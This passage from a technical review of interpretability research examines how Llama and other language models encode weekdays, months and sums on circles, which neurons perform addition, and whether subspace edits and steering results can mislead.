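$$h' = h + \frac{\alpha r\sin\theta' - \hat s}{\lVert w_{\sin}\rVert^2}\,w_{\sin} + \frac{\alpha r\cos\theta' - \hat c}{\lVert w_{\cos}\rVert^2}\,w_{\cos}, \qquad \theta' = \frac{2\pi n'}{T}.$$

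The gain $\alpha$ multiplies the original radius, and Feucht and colleagues set it to 10. The edit described here follows their step-by-step algorithm, which divides by the squared length of each probe vector. The formula in their main text divides by the length instead, so it reaches the target exactly only if those vectors have length 1.

For months, they edited periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 together. To change the sum for "six months after August" from 14 to 9, the edit sets these phases:

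| Period | Phase of 14 | Phase of 9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | half a turn |
| 5 | 288° | 288° | none |
| 10 | 144° | 324° | half a turn |
| 20 | 252° | 162° | 90° back |
| 50 | 100.8° | 64.8° | 36° back |

The answer should change from February to September. On a 12-month circle, that is a turn of 210 degrees forward or 150 degrees back, which matches none of these changes.

If the original point on the period-10 circle has radius 1, its cosine and sine coordinates are (−0.81, 0.59). Setting the phase to 324 degrees without any gain would move it a distance of 2, to (0.81, −0.59). With a gain of 10, it moves a distance of 11, to (8.09, −5.88). The phase on the period-5 circle is already right, but the gain still moves that point outwards by nine times its original radius.

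### How well the phase edits work

For each target sum, Feucht and colleagues edited every question in a task and averaged the output probabilities. On all four tasks, most of the probability moved to the intended answers. The circles from plain addition can steer answers to questions about months, which is good evidence of a shared representation because the probes could not have learned anything specific to the calendar.

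But these averages hide large differences between questions. Edits to "seven months after January" worked for most targets, while edits to "three months after January" largely failed. If the target got 90% of the probability on two thirds of the questions and none on the rest, the average would be 60%, and the plot would still show a clear effect. Feucht and colleagues don't report how often their phase edits succeeded. In the same model, the directions that Juan and colleagues found closest to the Fourier features recovered 84% of the effect of swapping their full set of learned directions, but this doesn't measure how often phase edits succeed.

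The month targets also ran only from 1 to 12, so no phase edit required Llama to convert a new sum that goes past December. Targets of 2 and 14 should both give February, although their phases on the period-10 circle are 72 and 144 degrees. Comparing the two would test base-ten addition against calendar rotation more directly. The swaps from plain addition include sums beyond one cycle, but they change more than the phases.

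Feucht and colleagues infer from the tenfold gain and the failures on individual questions that the features at layer 18 don't fully override what happens later. The rest of the hidden state may still contain evidence for the original sum, or later layers may redo some of the addition. Llama also rescales each hidden state to a standard size before every attention and MLP step, so greatly enlarging the circles makes everything else smaller in comparison. A successful edit at ten times the normal radius therefore shows that the circles can determine the answer when they dominate the hidden state, but not that they determine it alone at their normal size.

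Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, admits in a footnote to its account that this makes the story "compelling, but incomplete". It also concludes in that account that "the proof is in the steering", a claim that is too strong for an edit that needs so much amplification.

### The odd numbering of weekdays

Weekdays fit this account less neatly, because it isn't clear which number Llama assigns to each day. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into plain addition, the sums were consistently four higher than they would be with Monday as 1, as if Llama counted Monday as 5. But the results of the phase edits were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this "messy" and say they have no good explanation for the second numbering.

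The two numberings may be the same one with and without the tens digit. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11, and the next Monday is 12. The sums from 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to Friday, and their last digits run from 0 to 6, as if Saturday were 0. For weekdays, Feucht and colleagues edited only periods 2, 5 and 10, and numbers that differ by 10, such as 2 and 12, have the same phase at all three. This would explain most of the numbering but not the digit 6, which could mean Tuesday (6) or Friday (16).

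In the weekday edit, setting these phases can't determine the day by itself. With Monday numbered 5, a sum of 5 means Monday and a sum of 15 means Thursday, but both sums have the same phases on all three circles. The unedited part of the hidden state has to supply the tens digit.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that produce the sum. A neuron in Llama's MLPs computes two weighted sums of the hidden state, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by this product, to the hidden state:

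$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)\,d.$$

The vectors $g$ and $u$ determine what the neuron responds to, $d$ is the direction in which it writes, and SiLU is the nonlinear function. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons at layer 18 for which more than 0.4 of the length of $d$ lay in the directions they had learned for the sum. They chose this threshold by eye, and it gave 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The 16 neurons above the threshold for months and the 15 for weekdays were all among these 28.

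Each of the 28 neurons has an activation that rises and falls with the sum at a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. The neurons with the two longest periods matter only for plain addition, where sums can exceed 100.

The neurons in each group produce a phase together. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. Each period-5 neuron pushes the hidden state along its own direction in the plane of the period-5 circle, by an amount that depends on the two inputs. These pushes add up to a vector at roughly 144 degrees, the phase of 22. The period-10 group produces a vector near 72 degrees. The groups don't interfere with each other because they write in perpendicular directions.

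The multiplication inside these neurons may supply the products of cosines needed to add two angles, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. In one period-5 neuron, $g$ responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and $u$ responds when the duration leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five, so their product depends on both inputs. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between $g$ and $u$ in this way. Feucht and colleagues only hypothesise that this split helps Llama combine the inputs, and they don't derive the full trigonometric formula from the weights. For plain addition, both $g$ and $u$ respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons, which makes the computation harder to interpret.

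### Removing the neurons

The next table shows how Llama's accuracy changed when Feucht and colleagues altered the activations of the neurons in layer 18. The calendar and clock figures are for durations of up to one cycle.

| | Normal | All other neurons in the layer 18 MLP set to zero | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
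| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

Llama keeps most of its accuracy when only these 28 neurons are active in the layer 18 MLP, so the rest of that MLP matters little for these questions. The drop in accuracy on addition comes mostly from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

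But the 28 neurons are only part of Llama's adding mechanism. The test in the second column leaves every other layer intact, and when the 28 are silenced, Llama still gets 24% of sums and 37% of month questions right, far above chance. Other components must be able to do some of the adding, which may also be why the phase edits need so much amplification.

Reversing the neurons' signs does more damage than silencing them because it moves each group's phase half a turn from the correct one. This amounts to adding 5 on the period-10 circle, 10 on the period-20 circle, and 2.5 on the period-5 circle, though whole numbers can't differ by 2.5. No single sum is consistent with all three shifts.

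Silencing only the two period-2 neurons moved probability on month questions from the correct month to its neighbours, as the account predicts. Without a signal for odd and even, a sum of 14 is harder to tell from 13 or 15, so February loses probability to January and March. Unlike most deletions, this one also lets us predict which wrong answers should become more likely.

Zeroing the 28 neurons also reduced accuracy when Feucht and colleagues reworded the questions. For a question about what time a flight leaves, though, the rest of the layer 18 MLP seems to be at least as important as those neurons. Llama's normal accuracy on that question was 39%, and it fell to 23% without the 28 neurons and to 20% with only those neurons.

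### What the month circle is for

Engels and colleagues changed the month on its own token, "August", before attention copied it to the last token, while Feucht and colleagues changed the sum at the last token, after the layer 18 MLP had combined the inputs. Later layers can read the question's month from the month circle even if the model does not use that circle to add six.

Suppose a circle edit moves "August" to November in "six months after August". If Llama then represents the month as 11, it computes 11 + 6 = 17 and converts this to May. A model that made half a turn from November would also output May, so the edit doesn't distinguish the two methods. The later circle of answers is also consistent with Llama computing the sum first, since the conversion could produce the circle afterward. The circle therefore gives little reason to infer a Clock with period 12.

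Nobody has shown how Llama converts August's position on the 12-month circle to the base-ten phases of 8. Feucht and colleagues also leave the conversion from 14 to February to future work. They didn't test questions that count backwards or ask for the distance between two months, and they don't claim that other models use the same mechanism.

### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* gives a different description of how neurons do arithmetic. It mainly studies Llama 3 8B, with further tests on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. For each of the four basic operations, the study patched single neurons at the last token and kept the 200 most influential in each of the last 16 layers of Llama 3 8B. Each operation's 3,200 neurons, together with the important attention heads and the earlier layers, were enough to reproduce most of the model's scores for correct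 answers.

The next step was to match neurons with simple rules about whether a number or result lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder or contains certain digits. If a rule applies to 500 prompts, for example, a neuron matches it when those prompts make up at least 60% of the 500 that activate the neuron most. For rules about results, the test also considers how much the neuron raises the logit of the correct answer. Of the influential neurons, 91% matched at least one rule. Each influential neuron raises the logit of the correct answer only slightly, so the model needs many of them together.

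Accuracy started at about 95%. Silencing all neurons that follow a given rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Silencing neurons for several rules that applied to one prompt did far more damage than silencing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

These findings conflict with Feucht and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Both studies find that a small share of MLP neurons has large effects, and, as in GPT-J, a neuron with a short period can also be described as following a rule about remainders or last digits. The neuron counts are compatible too, because Feucht and colleagues' 28 come from one layer and their test doesn't alter the MLPs in any other layer, whereas the 3,200 cover half the model.

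The two accounts differ on how the neurons combine. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes an unordered collection of rules, each of which makes some answers more likely. Feucht and colleagues find groups of neurons with separate periods, whose outputs add up to the phase of the sum. Silencing the neurons for one rule can't distinguish between these descriptions, because removing a neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 should hurt those sums most whether the neuron is an isolated rule or part of a circle.

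Phase edits are a better test. If the rules were unrelated, changing several angles together would be unlikely to produce a particular new sum, and editing circles found in plain addition would be even less likely to do so in questions about months. The average results therefore favour an organised procedure at layer 18. Given the amplification and the failed questions, many other contributions remain possible.

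Both descriptions may apply, but to different parts of the model. Feucht and colleagues explain how one layer forms a sum, but the model must still turn that sum into a logit for one token. Neurons that favour a single range of results could help with that. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, one sample neuron from the last layer favours results in the 250s, while one from layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by five. But a few examples can't establish that different parts of the model handle these two steps, and another neuron, from layer 16, responds to a range of input numbers.

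The studies also differ in scope and in what they count as an algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* reports that any two operations share only about half of their influential neurons, so an account of addition may not carry over to multiplication or division. It also contrasts the model's errors with the reliability of a genuine algorithm. But neurons that add angles only approximately would produce errors too, so imperfect accuracy doesn't rule out a common procedure.

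Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the heuristics approach to arithmetic problems written as symbols, Python code and word problems, in three Llama 3 models. They found a small set of influential neurons shared by all three formats, which mostly followed the same kinds of rules in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction.

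The copied activations come from a run in which the model had already computed the correct answer for the same numbers, so they may just contain that answer. The transfer shows that the model can use the answer in another format, but not why it originally failed. The overlap between the neurons is more informative because it supports the idea that Llama models reuse their arithmetic components for differently worded questions, whether one calls those components heuristics or parts of an adding circuit.

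## When a successful subspace edit can mislead

If an edit moves Monday to Thursday and the model's answer changes to match, the edited part of the hidden state was sufficient to steer the answer under the conditions of that edit. It is necessary only if the model fails without it. A part can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. For example, if a model stores the day twice, editing one copy may change the answer even though the model could answer correctly without that copy.

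Suppose, with invented numbers, that the circle adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of the answer for the day it encodes, and that a second copy of the day elsewhere in the hidden state adds 5. For "Two days from Monday is", Saturday's logit minus Wednesday's would be as follows.

| Circle | Second copy | Saturday minus Wednesday | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday | −8 | Wednesday |
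| Thursday | Monday | −2 | Wednesday |
| Thursday | Averaged out | +3 | Saturday |
| Averaged out | Monday | −5 | Wednesday |

In this model, changing only the circle doesn't override the second copy. Changing the circle after averaging out the second copy shows that later layers can use the circle when nothing conflicts with it. But the circle isn't necessary for the answer, since the model still answers "Wednesday" without it.

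Engels and colleagues averaged out everything except the circle because a "backup" circuit might otherwise interfere, and they describe their edit as a test of sufficiency. None of their baselines removes only the circle, so we can't tell from them whether the circle is necessary in Mistral or Llama.

### How a silent direction can change the answer

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that even sufficiency can be an artefact of the edit. They study patches that replace a vector's coordinate along one direction with its value from another prompt. Such a patch can change the answer only if that coordinate differs between the prompts and the direction affects later computation. A direction can meet both conditions by combining a component that differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output with an unrelated, dormant component.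 The dormant component could affect the output but hardly varies in normal use.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is always $x$. The third number determines the output, the first has no effect, and the second is dormant. Suppose the input is 1 and we try to make the network output 5 by patching only the first two numbers from a run on the input 5.

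| What the patch copies | First two numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both numbers | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Only the coordinate along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2) | 5 |
| Only the coordinate along $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ | (3, −2) | −3 |

The patch along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ succeeds in four steps:

1. The two runs differ by (4, 0), which is a distance of $4/\sqrt2$ along this diagonal.
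2. The patch moves the point by that distance along the diagonal, which adds 2 to both numbers.
3. The second number becomes 2, a value that no input produces.
4. The network doubles it, so the output rises from 1 to 5.

The answer is exactly right, although the network normally makes no use of either number.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off as John hands something over, so the next word should be "Mary". They then found one direction in an MLP's neuron activations using distributed alignment search, which trains directions to change the answer. Patching this direction reduced the model's lead for "Mary" over "John" by 46.7%, while patching all the MLP's neurons increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction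 shrank to 13.5%.

MLPs are especially vulnerable to this. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger misleading direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

The hidden state at the last token gave a better result. Patching along a learned direction there reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse it. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that does not affect the main later attention heads. Patching the full state gave 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues consider this direction faithful to the model's computation and recommend applying such methods to the hidden state, through which every earlier component's contribution at that token must pass.

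### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as a normal result of how networks spread information over many neurons.

They also argue that the toy network's genuine direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, fails the test for illusions. This direction is the sum of $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which affects the output, and $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't, because the doubled second number cancels the third. Patching along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but they calculate that patching along the effective part alone gives only 1.8.

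The value of 1.8 depends on keeping the effective part at its original length of 0.45. Patching normally requires a direction of length 1, which gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that this rescaling would increase the discrepancy, but in their example it removes the discrepancy. The misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled test, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. We therefore can't use the toy network to judge whether the test works. In GPT-2, however, the test did distinguish the MLP direction from the one in the hidden state.

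Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. The MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They also note that if the model's probability for one name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, this would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a large shift from a single direction matters even if the answer stays the same. In any case, the low rate of changed answers doesn't explain why one direction has an effect that the whole MLP lacks.

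In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may only produce one particular answer. Their objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names, places and sentence templates in the test.

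### Learned directions that beat the full patch

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned edits with a patch of the full hidden state, which involves no training. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the patch add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, patching along the two diagonals changes the output by +4 and −4, and copying both numbers changes it by 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and training that rewards larger effects favours such parts.

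In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they learned a direction in the last hidden state before the output. Patching it moved the model's verdict on a film three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the natural effect. Learned directions also had a larger effect than the full patch at most of the places they tested inside the models, so working on the hidden state only partly protects against misleading results. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful has a larger effect than its full patch, 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

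In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on all the unedited test prompts, and switching them off shows which edits depend on them. When the pathways were of a kind that shows up in single neurons, 81–100% of the successful learned edits on a pronoun task owed more than half of their effect to the planted pathways. Edits readily learn to use such shortcuts during training if they exist.

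Misleading edits seem to be less common in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented training from using the directions most likely to carry the answer. Their detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range, so the true shares could be higher.

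### Exposure of the date and number edits

Edits are most at risk of misleading when researchers choose the directions for their effect on the answer. These are the swaps that Feucht and colleagues learned in Llama 3.1 8B and the search that Juan and colleagues trained. Feucht and colleagues started each search within the directions that explain at least 90% of the variation in the hidden states, but training could then move the search away from them.

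Their held-out test gives little protection. Llama answers about 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, and all 4,096 training and test pairs came from those, so almost every prompt in the test pairs must also have appeared in many training pairs. Comparing the subspace edit with the full-layer patch would help, but it would need logit differences, because hit rates can't show the edit having a larger effect on pairs where the full patch already succeeds.

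The next table compares the safeguards in the main studies.

| Edit | Directions fitted to | Source of the new value | Transfer | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday and month circles, Engels and colleagues | Hidden states and labels | Label | Plane found in general text; other layers | Not of the circle alone |
| Helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark | Hidden states and labels | Label | Numbers left out of the fit | Helix directions |
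| Digit circles, Levy and Geva | Hidden states and labels | Half a turn, enlarged 19 times | Probes read new numbers | None |
| Learned swaps, Feucht and colleagues | Model's answers | Another prompt | Between addition and calendar | Neurons that write to these directions |
| Phase edits, Feucht and colleagues | Hidden states and labels | Chosen sum, enlarged 10 times | From addition to calendar | Same neurons |

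Fitting directions without using the model's answers matters most, because nothing in the fit then favors a dormant direction. The helix is especially safe because its columns describe how hidden states change with the number, and hidden states hardly vary along a dormant direction. Engels and colleagues get similar protection by keeping only the five directions with the most variation.

The probes used for the digit flips and phase edits are less reliable guides for editing, because the best directions for reading a value can differ from the directions in which the model encodes it. Suppose a number changes only the first of two coordinates, while unrelated noise changes both equally. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise. An edit along that probe therefore changes the second coordinate too, although changing the number would not. This may be one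 reason the digit flips and phase edits had to be scaled up by large factors, while the circle and helix edits did not. But the circle and helix edits also remove the rest of the hidden state, which could explain the difference equally well.

Computing the target from a label prevents the edit from copying other information from a second prompt, such as its finished answer. But it doesn't show that the direction is genuine, since one could also compute a target along the misleading diagonal.

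Shuffled-order controls test whether an edit succeeds only because the fit is flexible. If a helix fitted to scrambled numbers steered the answer just as well, the order of the numbers would be irrelevant to the edit's success. The weekday phase edits need a similar control because Feucht and colleagues picked Saturday as 0 after finding that it gave the most consistent results. With periods 2, 5 and 10, there are ten distinguishable starting points, and reporting the results for all ten would show how much the choice matters. They handled the weekday swaps better. They found an offset of four when patching into addition, then used it to predict the results of patching the other way.

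Transfer to new examples of the same task doesn't rule out a misleading edit, since the misleading direction in GPT-2 also worked with new names and templates. Transfer from addition to months is much stronger evidence. The Fourier probes were never trained to produce months, so a shortcut learned from addition would give the right months only by luck. The learned directions did play a small part in the months test, because Feucht and colleagues used them to decide which periods to edit.

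A dormant direction can also make a removal test misleading. Suppose the toy network's inputs average 3. Mean-ablating the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ turns the vector for input 5 from (5, 0, 5) into (4, −1, 5), and the output falls to 3. Every other input also gives 3, so the diagonal looks indispensable. Mean-ablating both of the first two numbers leaves the output at 5, correctly showing that the network doesn't normally rely on them. The helix removal is therefore convincing mainly because the helix fits natural variation. Setting whole neurons to zero, as Feucht and colleagues did, is safer still, because it changes nothing if a neuron is normally silent.

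### Correct answers only, or every question

Kantamneni and Tegmark patched only sums that GPT-J solves. Feucht and colleagues trained and tested their learned swaps only on questions that Llama answers correctly, but they applied their phase edits to every question. Engels and colleagues also edited every question.

Testing only solved questions keeps the model's mistakes out of the score, but it also changes the mix of questions. Llama answers 188 of the 288 month questions correctly. The 66 questions that stay within the calendar year make up 23% of the full set and 35% of the solved ones. The test of the learned swaps therefore under-represents questions in which Llama has to convert a sum above 12, the hardest step for it. The swaps' 85.2% hit rate for the resulting month applies only to questions Llama answers correctly, and could be lower over all questions.

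Testing every question avoids this selection, but some of the failures may then be Llama's usual mistakes and not failures of the edit.

### Edits beyond the normal range

A large enough edit can change a model's answer even along a direction that normally contributes little to it. Suppose a direction usually shifts the logit difference by 0.3 and the original answer leads by 2.5. Enlarging that shift tenfold, to 3, changes the answer, although the direction normally supplies only about an eighth of the shift required.

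Setting the phases to 9 gives September and setting them to 10 gives October. Enlargement alone wouldn't explain this difference, so later layers can evidently decode these phases. Repeating the edits with enlargement factors from 1 to 10 would help measure how much the phases contribute in normal use.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that hidden states don't vary along a dormant direction on ordinary inputs, so any movement along one takes the model outside its natural states. But distance from natural states is a poor warning sign. On Liu and Chen's pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural hidden state was worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on planted pathways.

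Liu and Chen had more success by examining later layers. They forced each later neuron back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The same test on the phase edits would show whether the model still prefers "September" when later neurons stay within their range for ordinary questions with that answer.

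## Stopping between two weekdays: smooth or stepwise answers

All the weekday edits so far move a point from one day's position to another's, but an edit can also stop partway. Monday is at 0 degrees and Tuesday at 51.4, so rotating Monday's point by 25.7 degrees puts it halfway between them. If the model treats the circle as a continuous scale, this point should mean something in between, such as the night from Monday to Tuesday or an even chance of either day, and the answer should change gradually as the point moves. If the model distinguishes only seven positions, the answer should barely change near either day and switch quickly around the halfway point.

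The sweep of angles and radii in Mistral can't distinguish these two cases, because Engels and colleagues recorded only the top answer.

### Very early on Monday

In most prompts, the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. To fill the gaps, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days, and projected the hidden states at layer 30 onto the plane in which the plain day names vary most. "Very early" moved each day's point towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They conclude that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

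They made no edit in this test and reported no angles, although a continuous scale would imply specific ones. A week has 168 hours, so each hour should span about 2.1 degrees. If plain "Monday" stands for noon on Monday, then 1 a.m. should be 23.6 degrees earlier, almost halfway to Sunday. A much smaller shift toward Sunday would be weak evidence for such a scale, because "very early on Monday" might slightly resemble "Sunday" for other reasons.

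### Fifty stops along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, inserted in-between points into Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and edited the last token at layer 28 of 32, where the hidden state represents the answer and not the starting day. The method has five steps:

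1. Reduce the hidden states to their first 64 principal components.
2. Average the states of all questions with the same correct answer, which gives seven points for weekdays or twelve for months.
3. Join the averages in a loop with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through each of them.
4. For a pair of days, such as Monday and Thursday, mark 50 points along the curve from one to the other.
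5. Insert each point into 16 randomly chosen questions, leave everything outside the 64 components unchanged, and average the output probabilities.

As the inserted point moved from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Probability also moved through the months in order. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes each step along the curve as moving probability from one weekday to its neighbour.

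Wurgaft and colleagues used a straight line between the two averages as a baseline. On an ideal circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as the days themselves. Along such lines, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint some of it went to unrelated words. The baseline isn't perfectly matched, because the straight-line edit replaced the entire hidden state and the curve edit replaced only 64 components. But the ordered transitions along the curve are informative even without this comparison.

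Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances in the hidden states with distances in the outputs. They described each output by eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else, and measured the gap between two outputs $p$ and $q$ with the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left\lVert\sqrt p - \sqrt q\right\rVert.$$

They fitted a second closed curve through the seven average outputs. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. With straight-line distances between the hidden states, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

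The high correlations are weak evidence about the space between days. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated them without any edits, and the points between days on both curves come from interpolation, not from the model. Any two loops that pass through the seven days in the same order, at roughly even spacing, would give a high correlation. Evidence for smooth answers has to come from the 50-point edits.

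Even there, averaging over 16 questions may make the changes look more gradual than they are. If the answer to each question switched abruptly from Monday to Tuesday, but at a slightly different point on the curve, the average would still change gradually.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, build on this work but say they don't claim that the model has a true smooth surface of this kind. They call their data "finite and clustered" and note that the researcher must give the spline method both the labelled averages and the order in which to join them. Their method instead learns its paths from differences between outputs. On weekdays and months, these paths kept the outputs closer to the model's natural ones than the spline did. A smooth sequence of answers therefore doesn't establish that the model uses the spline's shape.

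### The same move at layer 2

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the smooth answers depend on editing close to the output. With only a few layers left, a gradual change in the hidden state translates fairly directly into a gradual change in the logits. They therefore edited Llama 3.1 8B at layer 2, which leaves many more layers to process a point between two weekdays.

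Their main prompts were 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated with all seven days. A question about weekdays forces the model to choose among seven words, which could itself make the answers change in steps. Day names receive 74% of the next-token probability after Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, but 2% after these sentences.

Gupta and colleagues also fitted a closed spline through the seven weekday averages, this time in the full hidden state at the weekday token. Their edit is

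$$h' = h + \sigma(u) - c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the average for the day in the sentence and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the curve. The position runs from 0 to 1, so with Monday at 0, the point halfway to Tuesday is at $u = 1/14$. Like a rotation, the edit keeps whatever is specific to the sentence.

They moved around the curve in equal steps and measured how much each step changed the output probabilities and the later hidden states at the sentence's final full stop. Steps near a weekday changed them little, while steps between weekdays changed them a lot. The total change, plotted against position, rises like a staircase that is flat at each weekday. The rise was smoother when they made the edit at layer 28.

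The staircase forms at least partly before the final conversion into tokens. With the edit fixed at layer 2, the contrast between the slow and fast stretches grew progressively from layer 3 to layer 31.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on the questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. Editing the weekday token at layer 2 gave steps again, and editing the last token at layer 28 gave smooth changes. The two edits differ in more than depth, because the weekday token holds the starting day and the last token holds the answer. Edits to the weekday token stop affecting the answer by layer 22, and edits to the last token don't succeed before layer 18. The smooth and stepwise results concern different representations, so they don't contradict each other. The steps grow gradually across layers, which is better evidence than this comparison that later computation sharpens them.

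The replication also measured how often whole-day moves produced the correct new answer, which Engels and colleagues didn't report for their circle edits. Moving the weekday token along the curve worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14. At the last token, the success rate reached 83% by layer 31.

### Steps elsewhere in language models

Similar steps appear between prompts that have nothing to do with weekdays. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They gradually shifted the hidden state at the last token after the first layer from that of the first prompt to that of the second. The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts,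 the jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while in models with random weights the output changed at an almost even rate.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. They suggest that prompts with similar meanings share a region, because the output changed almost evenly between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". If so, "On Monday, she missed her train" and "On Tuesday, she missed her train" might share a region too, so the steps between days are not a trivial result. But the evidence for shared regions comes from three pairs of prompts in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger models of the same family.

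### Seven minima in sensitivity

Moving along the fitted curve tests only one path. Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly the model reacts to small changes in any direction, both on the curve and around it. Let $x$ be the hidden state on the weekday token at layer 2 and $y$ the hidden state at the end of the sentence at layer 28. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of all the rates at which one changes with the other:

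$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

A small nudge $v$ to $x$ changes $y$ by approximately $Jv$. To summarise the matrix in one number, Gupta and colleagues used its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. For a nudge of length $\varepsilon$ in a random direction,

$$\text{average of } \lVert Jv\rVert^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{d}\,\lVert J\rVert_F^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in $x$, which is 4,096 in Llama. A low norm means that small changes at that point tend to have little effect later, whatever their direction.

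They estimated this norm at 56 positions around the curve and 17 distances from its centre, from zero to 1.6 times the normal radius. The norm had seven minima, one at each weekday. Areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the days like the spokes of a wheel, with more sensitive areas between them.

Gupta and colleagues take low sensitivity at a point as a sign that similar hidden states normally occur in the model. They base this on earlier findings, including those of Janiak and colleagues, that small changes to hidden states from real text tend to have little effect. By this measure, the hidden states at the seven days seem more typical of the model than those between them.

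The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the nudge. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model is between two weekdays than at a weekday.

| Direction of the nudge | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to all differences between days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
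| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

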